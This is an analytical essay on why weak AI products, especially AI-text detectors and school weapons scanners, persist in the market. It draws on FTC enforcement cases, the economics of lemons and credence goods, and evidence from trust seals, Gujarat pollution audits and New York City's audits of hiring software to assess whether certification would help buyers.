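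### What enforcement achieved

Both cases came more than two years after the companies began the sales or advertising in question.

| | Evolv | Workado |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the period at issue | April 2022, first contracts with a right to cancel | November 2022, first advertisements cited |
| Settlement announced | November 2024 | April 2025 |
| Delay | about 32 months | about 29 months |
| Fine | none | none |
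| Remedy for customers | 65 could cancel | an email |
| Known loss of business | 5 customers, about $445,000 a year | not published |

Workado stopped making the accuracy claims about ten months before the FTC announced its case and ended the paid subscription eight months before the announcement. The order could prevent new claims, but it did nothing for people who had already paid.

The law limited what the FTC could demand in Evolv's case. Ferguson explains that the FTC sued under a provision that, since a 2021 Supreme Court ruling, allows only orders about future conduct and no repayment for past deception. He thought even the schools' right to cancel was "on the very edge" of the FTC's authority, though lawful. Holyoak (2024), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, supported the complaint but not that part of the order. The right only released schools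 from future payments, so a district that had used the scanners for two years could not recover what it had already paid.

The cancellations were a small loss for Evolv. The 24 scanners were less than half a percent of the 5,323 it had installed by June 2024. The company put the affected revenue at $0.9 million over two years, according to *Commitments and Contingencies*, a note to its 2024 accounts. Evolv also faced investor lawsuits over its statements about effectiveness and revenue, and inquiries by the Securities and Exchange Commission and federal prosecutors. The lawsuits and inquiries may cost it more than the FTC case did, but they are partly about its accounting.

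Purchases did not fall overall. Baltimore's city schools signed a four-year, $5.46 million contract with Evolv in 2024, during the FTC inquiry that the company had made public in October 2023, according to Government Technology. Evolv's annual recurring revenue, the yearly value of its subscriptions, was roughly $100 million at the time of the settlement. Its *Press Contacts* page lists $140.5 million by the third quarter of 2026. Evolv (2026) reported 70 new customers in the second quarter of 2026.

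These totals include stadiums and hospitals as well as schools. SecurityInfoWatch's *Evolv Reports Rapid Growth Across Education, Stadium Security* (2025) notes that Evolv's recurring revenue also rose partly because the company switched to supplying customers directly. Sales might have grown faster without the case. Some buyers became more cautious. A sheriff's office in Tennessee, for example, said it would evaluate other technologies before spending more on Evolv's.

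Enforcement most clearly affects what the two companies may claim. Each violation of the Workado order can cost the company up to $53,088, which gives it a reason to test its detector before advertising another accuracy figure. Evolv needs evidence for any comparison with metal detectors. But the orders require both companies to show their evidence only to the FTC, not to a school that asks for it before buying.

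## Why might competition fail to remove weak tools?

Competition removes a weak product when buyers can tell that it is weak and lose something by choosing it. Schools that buy AI-text detectors often can't tell, a problem economists have studied since 1970. But some districts knew that detectors make mistakes and bought one anyway. Even a fully informed school may have reason to choose a weak tool, because the school gets most of the benefits while honest students bear most of the harm from false flags.

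### How bad products drive out good ones

Akerlof (1970) used second-hand cars as his example in *The Market for "Lemons"*. The owner of a car knows whether it is a bad one (a "lemon" in American slang), but a buyer doesn't. Good and bad cars therefore sell at the same price. That price is too low for many owners of good cars, who keep them, so most of the cars for sale are lemons.

The same could happen with software. Suppose that a validated tool, one with proper tests behind it, is worth 6 to a school and costs 5 to supply, while an unvalidated tool is worth 2 and costs 1. If schools could tell them apart, vendors could sell both kinds at a profit. But if half the tools are of each kind and schools can't tell which is which, they will pay at most the average value:

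0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × 2 = 4.

The validated vendor would lose 1 on every sale at that price, so it leaves the market. Once schools realise that only unvalidated tools remain, the price falls to 2. The unvalidated vendors still make a profit, but a school that would pay 5.50 for a validated tool can no longer find one.

If a share *s* of the tools is validated, schools will pay up to 2 + 4*s*, which covers a validated vendor's cost only when *s* is at least three-quarters. Below that level, no vendor can make the price cover that cost by improving its own product. In a market of 100 tools, for example, one vendor that starts validating raises the average value by only 0.04 but raises its own cost by 4.

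Trade can stop altogether when quality comes in many grades. In Akerlof's model, car quality is spread evenly between 0 and 2. Owners value a car at its quality, and buyers value it at 1.5 times its quality. At a price of 1, owners offer only cars of quality 1 or less. Their average quality is 0.5, which is worth 0.75 to a buyer, so nobody buys. The same happens at every other price, even though each car is worth more to a buyer than to its owner.

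Supplying one more school costs a software vendor very little, so a company that already has a good detector will keep selling it at 4. For the argument to apply to software, the cost of 5 has to include developing and testing the product. A vendor that can't recover this cost will probably stop doing that work, and a detector that nobody retrains for new AI models soon becomes weak.

Buyers in Akerlof's model suspect that quality may be poor, but real buyers may not. *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which people could make a decision themselves, such as whether a hotel review was fake, or delegate it to one of ten AI systems. Without information about quality, people used AI too little when few of the systems were bad and too much when many were. They learned only slightly over ten rounds. When the researchers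 showed each system's accuracy, people mostly avoided the bad ones, and the improvement was large enough to offset a doubling in the number of bad systems. The participants were individuals rather than procurement committees, but the result suggests that uninformed buyers may keep using weak tools instead of paying less for them.

### Why teachers learn little from using a detector

Akerlof noted that guarantees, licences and brand names can all reassure a buyer. He also observed that companies often attach an old brand to a new product, as Turnitin did when it added a detector to its plagiarism checker. A brand name works partly because disappointed customers can stop buying, but they can respond this way only to failures they notice.

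A car buyer usually notices a bad car within months, but the quality of some products can't be judged even after use. Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, introduced the term "credence good" for such products. Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011), in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, point out that the term now covers two situations. A driver whose car has broken down doesn't know which repair it needs, but can tell afterwards whether it runs. Someone who buys organic vegetables knows what they want, but can't tell even after eating them whether they got it. Detectors belong with products like the vegetables, which *Contesting fake news* (2025) calls "label credence goods".

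Much of the theory is about repairs. According to Chiu and Karni's *Competitive Equilibrium Fraud in Markets for Credence-Goods* (2020), Darby and Karni's argument relied on the same expert diagnosing the fault and selling the repair, which gives the expert a reason to recommend too much work. Detector companies both diagnose the problem and sell the remedy only to a small extent, for instance when Turnitin publishes figures on how much student writing comes from AI.

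A teacher who uses a detector sees its flags and how students react to them. Suppose it flags 20 essays, and 15 of the students admit to using AI while 5 deny it. Those five may be lying, or the detector may have wrongly flagged them. The teacher can't tell whether a quarter of the flags are wrong or none are, because the responses look the same either way. The teacher learns even less about the AI-written essays that the detector missed, because nobody asks those students anything. John Grady, the Ohio teacher who said that about 75% of students admit to using AI, therefore has good evidence that some flags are right but very little about how many are wrong.

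A detector is a credence good only in ordinary use, because anyone can test it on a text of known origin. Michigan Public reports that Carrie Cofer, a high-school teacher in Cleveland, uploaded a chapter of her doctoral dissertation to GPTZero, which rated it about 90% AI-written. One chapter can't establish an error rate, but it let her see a false positive, which she might not have recognized in a year of marking flagged essays. She said she would advise her district against paying for a detector.

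### Does competition help when buyers can't judge quality?

Dulleck and colleagues tested this with 936 participants, who played customers and sellers in a market for repairs. Each customer needed either a minor or a major service, and only the seller knew which. A seller could save money by providing the minor service to someone who needed the major one. The table shows efficiency, the share of the possible gains from trade that participants achieved.

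| Rule for sellers | Customer assigned to one seller | Customer chooses between sellers |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | 18% | 13% |
| Must charge for the service actually provided | 16% | 34% |
| Must provide a sufficient service | 84% | 92% |
| Both | 81% | 88% |

With no rule, competition cut the average price from 7.1 to 5.4 and raised the share of customers who bought from 45% to 73%. Efficiency didn't improve, because sellers often gave customers less than they needed. Requiring sufficient service had a far larger effect than competition. The researchers call this requirement liability, but in the experiment it removed the option of providing too little. It therefore resembled a minimum standard more than the threat of a lawsuit.

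Competition is less likely to help with detectors than with these repairs, because schools seldom get a clear signal that a detector has failed. Customers in the experiment knew when a repair had failed, and those who had just received too little were less likely to buy in the next round.

A newer model covers products whose quality stays hidden. Zhang, Li and Bao (2026), in *AI as a Credence Good*, describe two companies that sell generative AI services and can each choose high or low quality. The better service makes fewer errors but is slower and costs more to supply. Its vendor can buy a truthful certificate, but only some users understand it. The advantage that the market sees is

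perceived advantage = λ × *v* − ℓ,

where *v* is the value of fewer errors, ℓ the inconvenience of the slower service and λ the share of users who understand the certificate. If *v* is 10, ℓ is 1 and λ is 30%, the market values the improvement at 2, although everyone who uses the better service gains 9. If the better service costs 5 more per user to supply, neither company will offer it.

Zhang and colleagues call this kind of outcome a quality trap. Unlike in Akerlof's market, no good vendor leaves, because nobody builds the good product in the first place. The model is theoretical and doesn't measure how many real buyers understand a test result. It also treats the buyer and the user as the same person. Zhang and colleagues note that in organisations the buyer, the user and the person harmed by an error are often different people, but they don't model this.

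In *Competition with Imperfectly Observed Offers*, Wolitzky (2026) reaches a more hopeful result for markets with fixed prices, such as procurement on a set budget. Each buyer gets an imperfect signal of every product's quality and chooses the product with the best signal. A seller that cuts quality is more likely to lose the sale when it has more rivals, so competition raises either quality or buyers' willingness to trust. If the signals are too noisy, however, buyers don't buy at all, no matter how many sellers there are.

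Schools have had very noisy signals about how well detectors work. In Chicago Booth Review's *Can You Catch AI-Written Reviews?* (2025), Brian Jabarian describes visiting vendors' websites that all claimed 99% success and having no way to check except by running a benchmark. In Wolitzky's model, buyers with such noisy signals might not buy. Many schools bought detectors anyway, which suggests that they wanted something besides accuracy.

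### A buyer who knows the error rate and still buys

Zi Shi, a student at Shaker Heights High School whose essay GPTZero had flagged, told NPR that people should treat a detector like a smoke alarm, which sometimes goes off for no reason. A family that installs a smoke alarm hears its false alarms and will replace one that keeps going off. When a school's detector gives a false alarm, the student deals with most of the consequences, so the school has less reason to replace it.

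Suppose a school can buy either a weak tool that flags 100 honest students a year or an accurate one that flags 10 (all numbers here are invented). Either tool provides $25,000 in total benefits by saving teachers time, deterring some cheating and letting the school show parents that it has acted. Each false flag costs the school $50 in staff time and the student $300 in lost time, distress and lower grades.

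| Dollars per year | No detector | Weak tool | Accurate tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits to the school | 0 | 25,000 | 25,000 |
| Price | 0 | −5,000 | −12,000 |
| School's cost from false flags | 0 | −5,000 | −500 |
| **Result for the school** | **0** | **15,000** | **12,500** |
| Honest students' cost from false flags | 0 | −30,000 | −3,000 |
| **Result for everyone** | **0** | **−15,000** | **9,500** |

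The school knows every figure in the table and still does best with the weak tool, even though the school and its students together would be better off with no detector. If each false flag cost the school more than about $78 ($7,000 in extra price divided by 90 fewer false flags), it would choose the accurate tool.

The table assumes that both tools deter cheating equally well, which is roughly right if they catch the same share of AI writing. Students are deterred by the extra risk of a flag from using AI, which is the detection rate minus the false positive rate. If a detector catches 85% of AI-written essays, raising its false positive rate from 1% to 10% reduces that extra risk from 84 to 75 percentage points. Deterrence falls by about a tenth, while ten times as many honest students are flagged. This calculation assumes that students know these rates, and real detectors may deter cheating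 less or more than a school expects.

Students seem to worry about detectors more than teachers do. In the Reddit discussions that *Group-Differentiated Discourse on Generative AI in High School Education* (2026) examined, students brought up detectors more often (31.9% against 20.4%), and some were anxious about false flags they had not yet received. People with a grievance are probably more likely to post, so these figures don't show how common such anxiety is among students.

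### What each explanation predicts

| | If buyers can't judge quality | If buyers don't bear the errors |
|---|---|---|
| Who buys weak tools | mainly buyers who don't know the error rates | also buyers who do |
| Effect of a clear independent test | sales move to the tools that did well | little change if accurate tools cost more |
| Effect of making false flags expensive for buyers | buyers grow wary of all tools | buyers choose accurate tools or none |
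| Remedy | better information | a change in who pays for errors |

Broward County's officials knew that detectors make mistakes when they defended their contract. This favours the view that buyers don't bear the consequences of the errors, but it isn't decisive, because the officials may not have known which detector was wrong least often.

Customers of Evolv, a weapons-scanner company, got more specific information from the FTC's allegations, yet 60 of the 65 that could cancel kept their contracts. Some may have had good results of their own.

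Buyers can also learn something from a vendor's silence about its test results. In theory, the best vendor publishes its results, the next best then publishes to avoid looking worse, and so on until only the worst has a reason not to. Erlei and colleagues note that this process often stops early in practice because sellers disclose selectively. Turnitin refused to let Bloomberg test its detector, yet according to Undark, institutions with over 71 million students in total still used its software in 2025. Many of these institutions mainly want the plagiarism checker, but they evidently didn't treat the refusal as a reason to leave.

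An accurate detector can win customers. The NeurIPS chairs chose Pangram, which had come first in Jabarian and Imas's test. But both explanations would predict that choice. The chairs are machine-learning researchers, so they could judge a test. They also had more to lose from mistakes than a school district does, because the authors they rejected are their colleagues and can complain in public. Good independent tests of commercial detectors are also recent, and a school with a contract until 2030 can't respond to them quickly.

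Many universities have decided against detectors altogether. *From Policing Provenance to Designing for Evidence* (Ansari, 2026) reviewed 55 policy documents, most of them from universities. Of the 23 that took a position on detectors, 16 rejected them, five accepted a score only as an indicator, and one required their use. Ansari chose the documents for variety, nearly half are British, and nine come from one university, so the proportions don't represent universities in general.

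A university that rejects every AI detector also rejects any good ones, so these refusals don't prove that informed buyers avoid only weak tools. The University of Waterloo rejected all detectors when it concluded that no product could identify AI writing effectively. It behaved much like Akerlof's used-car buyer, who judges each car by the average quality. Poor information can therefore hurt vendors of accurate tools even when it doesn't help vendors of weak ones.

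Prices fit Akerlof's argument less well. In *Machine learning models and the market for lemons*, Wheeler expected sellers of poor predictive models to undercut everyone else, since few customers can evaluate a model, but he found vendors charging as much as $900,000 for an unevaluated system meant to identify police officers at risk of misconduct. Wheeler sells competing services, so he has a reason to call other products overpriced, but buyers who assume the worst about an untested product would be unlikely to pay a high price for it.

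The detector market shows signs of both problems. Lack of information best explains why universities reject good and bad detectors alike. Districts that know about the errors keep buying, and the best explanation is that students bear the consequences.

### Making someone else pay for a false flag

If buyers lack information, publishing each product's error rates should help, and Wheeler advises buyers to have the vendor demonstrate its product on their own data. But the fully informed school in the table would still buy the weak tool. It would change its choice only if the school or the vendor had to bear part of the students' cost. For example, a university could agree to pay the legal costs of any student who wins an appeal, or a contract could require the vendor to refund part of the price for each false flag.

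Such rules require someone to establish that a flag was false, and the difficulty of doing so is also what makes a detector a credence good. Zhang and colleagues argue that liability works best when the harm from an error is large and traceable. The harm to a student can be large, but it is often impossible to prove who wrote the essay.

A contract could avoid this by measuring errors on essays of known origin. The school would run a few hundred human-written essays through the detector each year, and the vendor would owe a refund if the false positive rate exceeded the policy cap. A vendor penalized only for false positives could protect itself by flagging almost nothing, so the contract would also need to limit how much AI writing the detector may miss.

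## Would certification help buyers?

Certification would help a school choose a detector if the certificate showed how often the product is wrong, and if the vendor could not pick a lenient tester or hide a bad result. Most certificates now available or under discussion cover other things, such as a company's procedures or an auditor's training. Evidence from website seals, pollution audits and audits of hiring software suggests that whether buyers can rely on a certification scheme depends on its details.

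### What a certificate can attest

Many of the city officials who struggled to judge vendors' claims wanted someone else to vet AI products. A certificate may not meet that need, because it can cover four different things.

| What the certificate covers | Example | What the buyer of a detector would learn |
|---|---|---|
| A product's performance | the safety mark on a toaster | how often the tested version errs on the tested kind of text |
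| An organisation's processes | ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI | that the vendor has procedures for handling risks |
| An audit having taken place | New York City's bias audits of hiring software | that an auditor calculated certain figures |
| A person's competence | the professional certificates that the British government is preparing for | that the assessor has relevant training |

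Only a certificate of performance shows whether a tool works. A vendor can keep excellent records about a detector that wrongly flags 10% of honest essays, and a well-qualified auditor may never have run an essay through it. The other certificates can still be useful, as are the security reports that universities already ask for.

People in the industry admit that the labels are confusing. Patrick Sullivan of A-LIGN, a compliance firm, says in Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* that "AI audit" may mean a review of a company's governance or a test for unequal outcomes, and that assessors rarely describe clearly what they evaluated. Fathom is an American organisation that campaigns for independent verification of AI.

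Assessors can themselves be accredited. Groves and colleagues explain in their glossary that accreditation involves an official body, such as the United Kingdom Accreditation Service, checking whether an organisation is competent to audit or certify others.

### A trust seal that attracted the wrong websites

In the late 1990s websites began to display seals meant to reassure visitors. The best-known came from TRUSTe, which charged a site up to $7,999 a year. In *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, Edelman (2009) investigated whether sites with a seal were safer.

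A seal should make a visitor more confident only if trustworthy sites are more likely to have it than untrustworthy ones:

P(seal | trustworthy) > P(seal | untrustworthy).

Edelman proved that this holds exactly when trustworthy sites make up a larger share of sites with a seal than of sites without one, a condition he could measure.

Edelman's data came from SiteAdvisor, a company that visited websites automatically. It gave each sign-up form its own email address and counted the junk mail that followed. It also installed the sites' programs on a virtual computer and scanned for spyware. Edelman compared the results for about half a million popular sites with the membership lists of two certification schemes, TRUSTe and the stricter BBBOnLine.

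| Seal | Sites with the seal | Share untrustworthy | Share untrustworthy among sites without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRUSTe | 924 | 5.4% | 2.5% |
| BBBOnLine | 287 | 1.0% | 2.5% |

Sites with the TRUSTe seal were twice as likely to be bad as sites without it, though most were fine. The difference remained after Edelman controlled for a site's popularity and type, and when he looked only at sites with sign-up forms or downloads, which have more ways to fail SiteAdvisor's tests.

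Edelman's explanation is adverse selection, which Akerlof described in the used-car market. TRUSTe relied mostly on what sites told it about themselves. It had reportedly revoked two certificates in ten years, and none of the 3,416 complaints it had received since January 2003 led it to require a change. Dubious sites could therefore get the seal easily, and they had more to gain from it than sites that visitors already trusted.

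TRUSTe's membership also seems to have become less trustworthy as it grew. None of the 28 sites it had certified by January 1998 were untrustworthy, compared with 1.8% of 1,467 in January 2000 and 3.4% of 1,554 in January 2006. These figures are approximate because Edelman judged the earlier members by how they behaved later.

TRUSTe (2006) rejected the findings of an early version of the study. It said that 12% of applicants failed to earn the seal and that every certified site had to make changes first. Both statements could be true without contradicting Edelman, because a scheme can improve every site it certifies and still have members that are worse than the average site if the applicants start out bad enough.

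A stronger objection is that SiteAdvisor measured junk mail and spyware, while the seal was about privacy and its rules did not restrict how many emails a site sent or what software it offered. Edelman answers that users treat such seals as a general sign of good conduct. Buyers of AI tools could make the same mistake by taking a certificate for good management as proof of accuracy. Edelman also sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, so he was not entirely independent of the company whose data he used.

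BBBOnLine evaluated applicants in more detail and required them to belong to a local Better Business Bureau, which set its own rules. Only 3 of its 287 sites were untrustworthy, compared with about 7 expected at the rate for uncertified sites. At that rate, chance alone would produce 3 or fewer about 7% of the time, so the evidence that the stricter seal worked is suggestive but not firm. Checking sites properly was slow, and few sites chose to go through it. The scheme had issued only 631 certificates, had a backlog of applicants and later closed to new ones.

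### What changed when polluters stopped choosing their auditors

The best evidence on how to fix such a scheme comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, plants likely to pollute heavily have had to submit a yearly audit to the state's pollution regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor.

The safeguards looked strict. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years and required their members to have degrees in subjects such as chemistry and environmental engineering. It could strike off auditors who filed false reports, and no auditor could work for the same plant for more than three years in a row.

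Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year experiment with 473 of these plants. For a randomly chosen half, they made four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- They paid the auditor from a central pool, at a flat rate of 45,000 rupees (about $900) in the first year.
- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
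- In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the others 40,000 or 35,000.

The remaining plants kept the old system. They paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit. The researchers estimated that a proper audit cost roughly 40,000 at a textile plant, the most common kind of plant in the study. Some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements they reported.

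Towards the end of the second year, the researchers had college staff repeat readings at plants in both groups.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the legal limit, according to the repeat visits | 56% | 62% |
| Readings within the legal limit, according to the auditors | 85% | 67% |
| Share of the auditors' "within the limit" readings that were false | about 34% | about 8% |

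The last row can be calculated from the other two if auditors never reported a clean reading as a dirty one. It matters most to someone who has only the auditor's report. Under the old system, about one in three favourable readings was wrong, compared with about one in twelve under the new one. As a share of all readings, false reports of compliance fell from 29% to about 5%, a drop of roughly 80%.

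Auditors working under the old system reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles, while repeat visits found that 59% did. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' figures were just below the limit, which suggests that they chose numbers that would let a plant pass without looking suspiciously clean.

Many audit firms worked under both systems at once, including 15 of the 34 firms active in the second year. These firms reported higher pollution at plants in the new system than at the others. They evidently knew how to measure pollution, but under the old system they could lose a client by reporting it honestly. Plants in the new system also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which were most at risk from an accurate report.

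The experiment can't show which of the four changes mattered most, because every plant in the new system got all of them. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on one another. If plants still chose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would remain valuable to an auditor even with repeat visits. Without those visits, a plant could bribe its assigned auditor. The researchers also found evidence, though not from random assignment, that paying auditors for accuracy brought a further improvement in the second year.

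The researchers warn that their results may not carry over to other industries. But detectors are easier to check than factories in one respect. A factory's pollution varies from day to day, so an honest auditor and an honest inspector can get different readings, whereas a second tester who runs the same essay through the same version of a detector should get the same score.

### New York's bias audits of hiring software

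New York City was the first place in the world to require audits of commercial AI tools. Under Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, an employer that relies on an automated tool in hiring or promotion must have an independent auditor examine it every year. The employer must also post a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

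The auditor compares how often the tool selects people from different groups:

impact ratio = a group's selection rate / the selection rate of the most selected group.

If a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the impact ratio for women is 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. American regulators have long treated ratios below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. But Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can comply with it by publishing a ratio of 0.3, although other laws against discrimination still apply.

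The audit also doesn't measure whether the tool picks good employees. A program that chose applicants at random would usually have impact ratios close to 1 in a large sample, so an employer could publish excellent bias audit results for a tool that picks employees no better than chance.

*Null Compliance* (2024) reports a search for the bias audits that New York City requires employers to post if they use automated hiring tools. Five months after the law took effect, 155 students trained to act like job seekers spent up to 30 minutes checking each employer. Among 391 employers, they found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Of the 267 with open jobs in the city, 14 had posted an audit.

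These numbers don't show how many employers broke the law. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on the tool's score alone, gives it more weight than anything else or uses it to overrule other judgements. Two companies can therefore use the same software, and only one may need an audit. Each employer decides whether its own use is covered. When the researchers contacted employers, 23 of the 26 that replied said the law did not apply to them. The paper calls this "null compliance", meaning that when an audit is missing, outsiders can't tell whether the law required one.

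The published audits had suspiciously good results. At most 4% of the 386 published impact ratios were below 0.8, yet auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many, and perhaps most, tools on the market fall below that level. Several said that clients whose tools were covered by the law had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer took down a report with ratios below 0.8 for two groups, though it may have done so because it had stopped using the tool.

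An employer may have sound legal reasons not to publish an audit. Fines under the law are at most $547,500 a year for a single continuing violation, while a published audit showing unequal treatment could help applicants sue for much more. The study sampled mostly employers that hire Cornell graduates, so its figures may differ in other parts of the job market, but the incentive to withhold a bad result would be the same.

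For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues spent hundreds of hours collecting every audit they could find up to November 2024. They found 116 audits in 44 reports. The city keeps no central collection, and some employers replaced an old audit with a new one at the same web address.

Just over half of the audits had at least one impact ratio below 0.8. This is compatible with the low share in the earlier study, because each audit contains many ratios and only one has to be below 0.8 for the audit to count. But the published ratios are less certain than they look, because 83% of the audits lacked the race or sex of some applicants. If those applicants all belonged to the group whose ratio was being calculated, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. Under the milder assumption that they resembled the other applicants, 28% could have been.

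Other audits had little connection with the employer's own hiring. The law lets auditors pool data from several companies that use the same tool, so an employer can post an audit that includes few or none of its own applicants. When real data are scarce, auditors may use test data. About 16% of the reports did, and in at least one case the auditor had produced the applicants' scores with a random number generator, so the audit provided no information about the tool.

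In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, published a review of how New York City had enforced its AI hiring law between July 2023 and June 2025. The review called enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). City staff had looked at the audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible problems in the same audits. The Comptroller's staff also made test calls to the city's hotline, and 75% never reached the responsible department.

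That department, which handles consumer and worker protection, accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations. It promised better handling of complaints, written procedures and, where appropriate, demonstrations of the tools. It has also become generally more aggressive under Sam Levine, a commissioner who came from the FTC, according to WilmerHale's client advisory *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026). That may not extend to hiring software, since the department enforces many other laws.

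### Three conditions for a useful certificate

A performance certificate needs a test that measures the right thing. The three cases suggest that it also needs rules about who runs the test, who checks the result and what happens when a product fails.

The vendor should not choose or directly pay the assessor. TRUSTe earned a fee only when it approved a site. Gujarat's auditors faced the same incentive, and in the experiment there the same audit firms behaved differently under different rules, which is unusually good evidence that the incentive mattered. The industry can still fund assessments, as long as the money passes through a pool and an assessor's next job doesn't depend on a favourable report.

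Someone other than the original tester should repeat a sample of the tests. In Gujarat, the threat of losing a licence did not keep auditors honest when nobody regularly checked whether their readings were accurate. The checker also has to be competent and motivated, since in New York two teams read the same 32 companies' audits and came to very different conclusions.

Failures should be public. Suppose that a detector must flag none of 598 human-written essays to earn a certificate, and that its true false positive rate is 0.5%, just too high. It has a 5% chance of passing by luck. If the vendor can go to ten certifiers, each with its own essays, and publish only the best result, the chance of getting at least one certificate is

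1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%.

If ten certifiers test a tool and the vendor shows buyers only the one pass, the certificate is weak evidence that the tool works, even if every certifier was honest. A register that lists every test before it begins would let buyers see the nine failures as well.

A voluntary scheme that publishes failures will deter some vendors with doubtful products from applying. That does no harm if buyers treat the lack of a certificate as a warning. But Turnitin kept its customers after it declined to let Bloomberg test its detector, so buyers would probably have to make the certificate a condition of purchase.

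### How current proposals measure up

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and reviews through which an organisation controls its use of AI. An outside body can certify a company that meets these requirements.

The standard sets no maximum error rate for any product. A certified vendor may be more likely to test its detector after each update, which helps buyers somewhat, but the certificate doesn't include the results. The vendor also hires its own certifier. Duflo and colleagues name certification to ISO 14001, a similar standard for environmental management, as an example of a market in which the audited firm chooses and pays the auditor. Since 2025, another standard, ISO/IEC 42006, has set competence and impartiality requirements for the bodies that issue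 the AI certificates. However, a vendor that fails certification doesn't have to announce it.

The UK government's 2025 roadmap for third-party AI assurance starts with the people who carry out assurance. The government promised a consortium of interested organisations that would draft a voluntary code of ethics and a skills framework, to prepare for certifying professionals later. It also announced an £11 million fund for new assurance methods. The plan does not create a certificate that a school could ask a detector vendor to show.

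Two months before the roadmap appeared, Groves and colleagues published interviews with 15 people who work in or know the field. The interviewees broadly agreed that an assurance professional needs technical knowledge, a grasp of the law and experience of managing risk, but they disagreed about who should issue certificates. Some doubted that certificates would make assessors' methods consistent enough to improve the work. The researchers concluded that certifying professionals is not a complete solution.

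The researchers recommend separate tracks for different fields, because someone who can assess a financial model may know little about social media. Someone who certifies detectors, for example, would need to know how to sample student writing. Fifteen interviews can't show how common these views are, but the Gujarat results support the doubts about certification. The auditors there had the required degrees and a licence that the regulator renewed every two years, but they had no reason to report what they found.

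Fathom promotes American legislation under which governments would license private bodies, called independent verification organisations, to verify AI systems. An early version was California's SB 813, introduced in 2025. The original bill would have let the state's attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI developers, and a certificate would have helped a developer defend itself in some lawsuits. The bill did not become law that year.

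The idea behind such bills is a market in regulation. *AI Governance through Markets* (Tomei, Jain and Franklin, 2025) describes private regulators that compete to sell their services to the companies they oversee. Competition could bring better tests and lower costs, but it could also reward the most lenient verifier, as it did in Gujarat, where audits sold for less than an honest audit would have cost.

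Supporters rely on licensing to prevent this. Sullivan concedes to Fathom that people will always suspect bias in a "pay-for-play business", and he wants accreditors to make sure everyone follows the rules. But Gujarat's auditors also risked losing their licences. That threat would do little to deter verifiers unless the licensing body repeated some of their tests itself or paid someone else to do so.

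Worthless certificates are a more urgent problem when they also give companies legal protection. An ordinary certificate may eventually lose its appeal if customers stop believing it, but a company has reason to want one that helps in court even when no customer trusts it. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs an AI evaluation company, considers legal protection for independent evaluators one of the most useful things a law could offer. Edelman, by contrast, suggested that certifiers of website seals should be liable for their worst mistakes if they had been negligent. A law could do both by protecting evaluators who publish unwelcome results and leaving those who never ran the tests open to claims.

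The EU's AI Act classes software that monitors students for prohibited behaviour during tests as high-risk. But EU lawmakers agreed in 2026 to postpone the duties for such systems from August 2026 to December 2027, and most vendors will be able to assess their own compliance.

### Is an imperfect standard better than none?

Supporters of certification accept that today's standards are weak but argue that a market has to start with imperfect ones. Fathom's main example is American financial auditing. Before the securities laws of 1933 and 1934, investors had no standard way to check companies' financial claims. Shared accounting rules, licences and oversight developed over decades, often after a scandal. If buyers had waited for perfect rules, there would have been no auditing profession to improve.

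Buyers of AI assurance need help finding competent assessors. Shea Brown, who runs the audit firm BABL AI, told Fathom that clients "can't really tell who's legitimate". He also said that when firms invent their own tests, nobody can compare the results. Chowdhury said she has to work out with every client what a good result would be. A common standard, even a modest one, would spare assessors and clients that work and let buyers compare products.

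An outside auditor could also get past the secrecy that frustrated city officials. Tomei and colleagues argue that an auditor can inspect a system in confidence and report on its risks without exposing the technology.

The people Fathom quotes sell audits and evaluations, so they would benefit from a law or standard that increased demand. BABL AI, for instance, produced 16% of the New York audit reports that Gerchick and colleagues collected. Still, the sellers' account of the market fits what officials and researchers have reported.

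Local Law 144 provides some evidence for supporters of certification. It created work for at least 11 auditing firms and made data about hiring tools public for the first time. Researchers could identify the missing data and the random scores only because employers had to publish something. The Comptroller's review then listed problems for the city to fix.

Critics worry that, in the meantime, a certificate may give a product credibility that the evidence doesn't justify. Gerchick and colleagues found a vendor that described its bias audit as ensuring that its screening features "are not influenced by any biases", though the public version of the audit did not give the number of applicants in each group. One auditor passed tools even when it lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants, and the researchers found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool. When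 the law took effect, some news outlets reported that companies now had to prove their software was free of bias, which the law does not require.

Weak seals can also benefit the companies that display them. TRUSTe advertised that a property website had gained registrations after displaying its seal, and Edelman cites research on shopping sites in which sellers with a seal could charge more without losing customers. A vendor has little reason to choose a demanding certificate if a cheap one brings the same advantage. Evolv promoted a test whose independence the FTC later disputed, which shows how this could happen with safety products.

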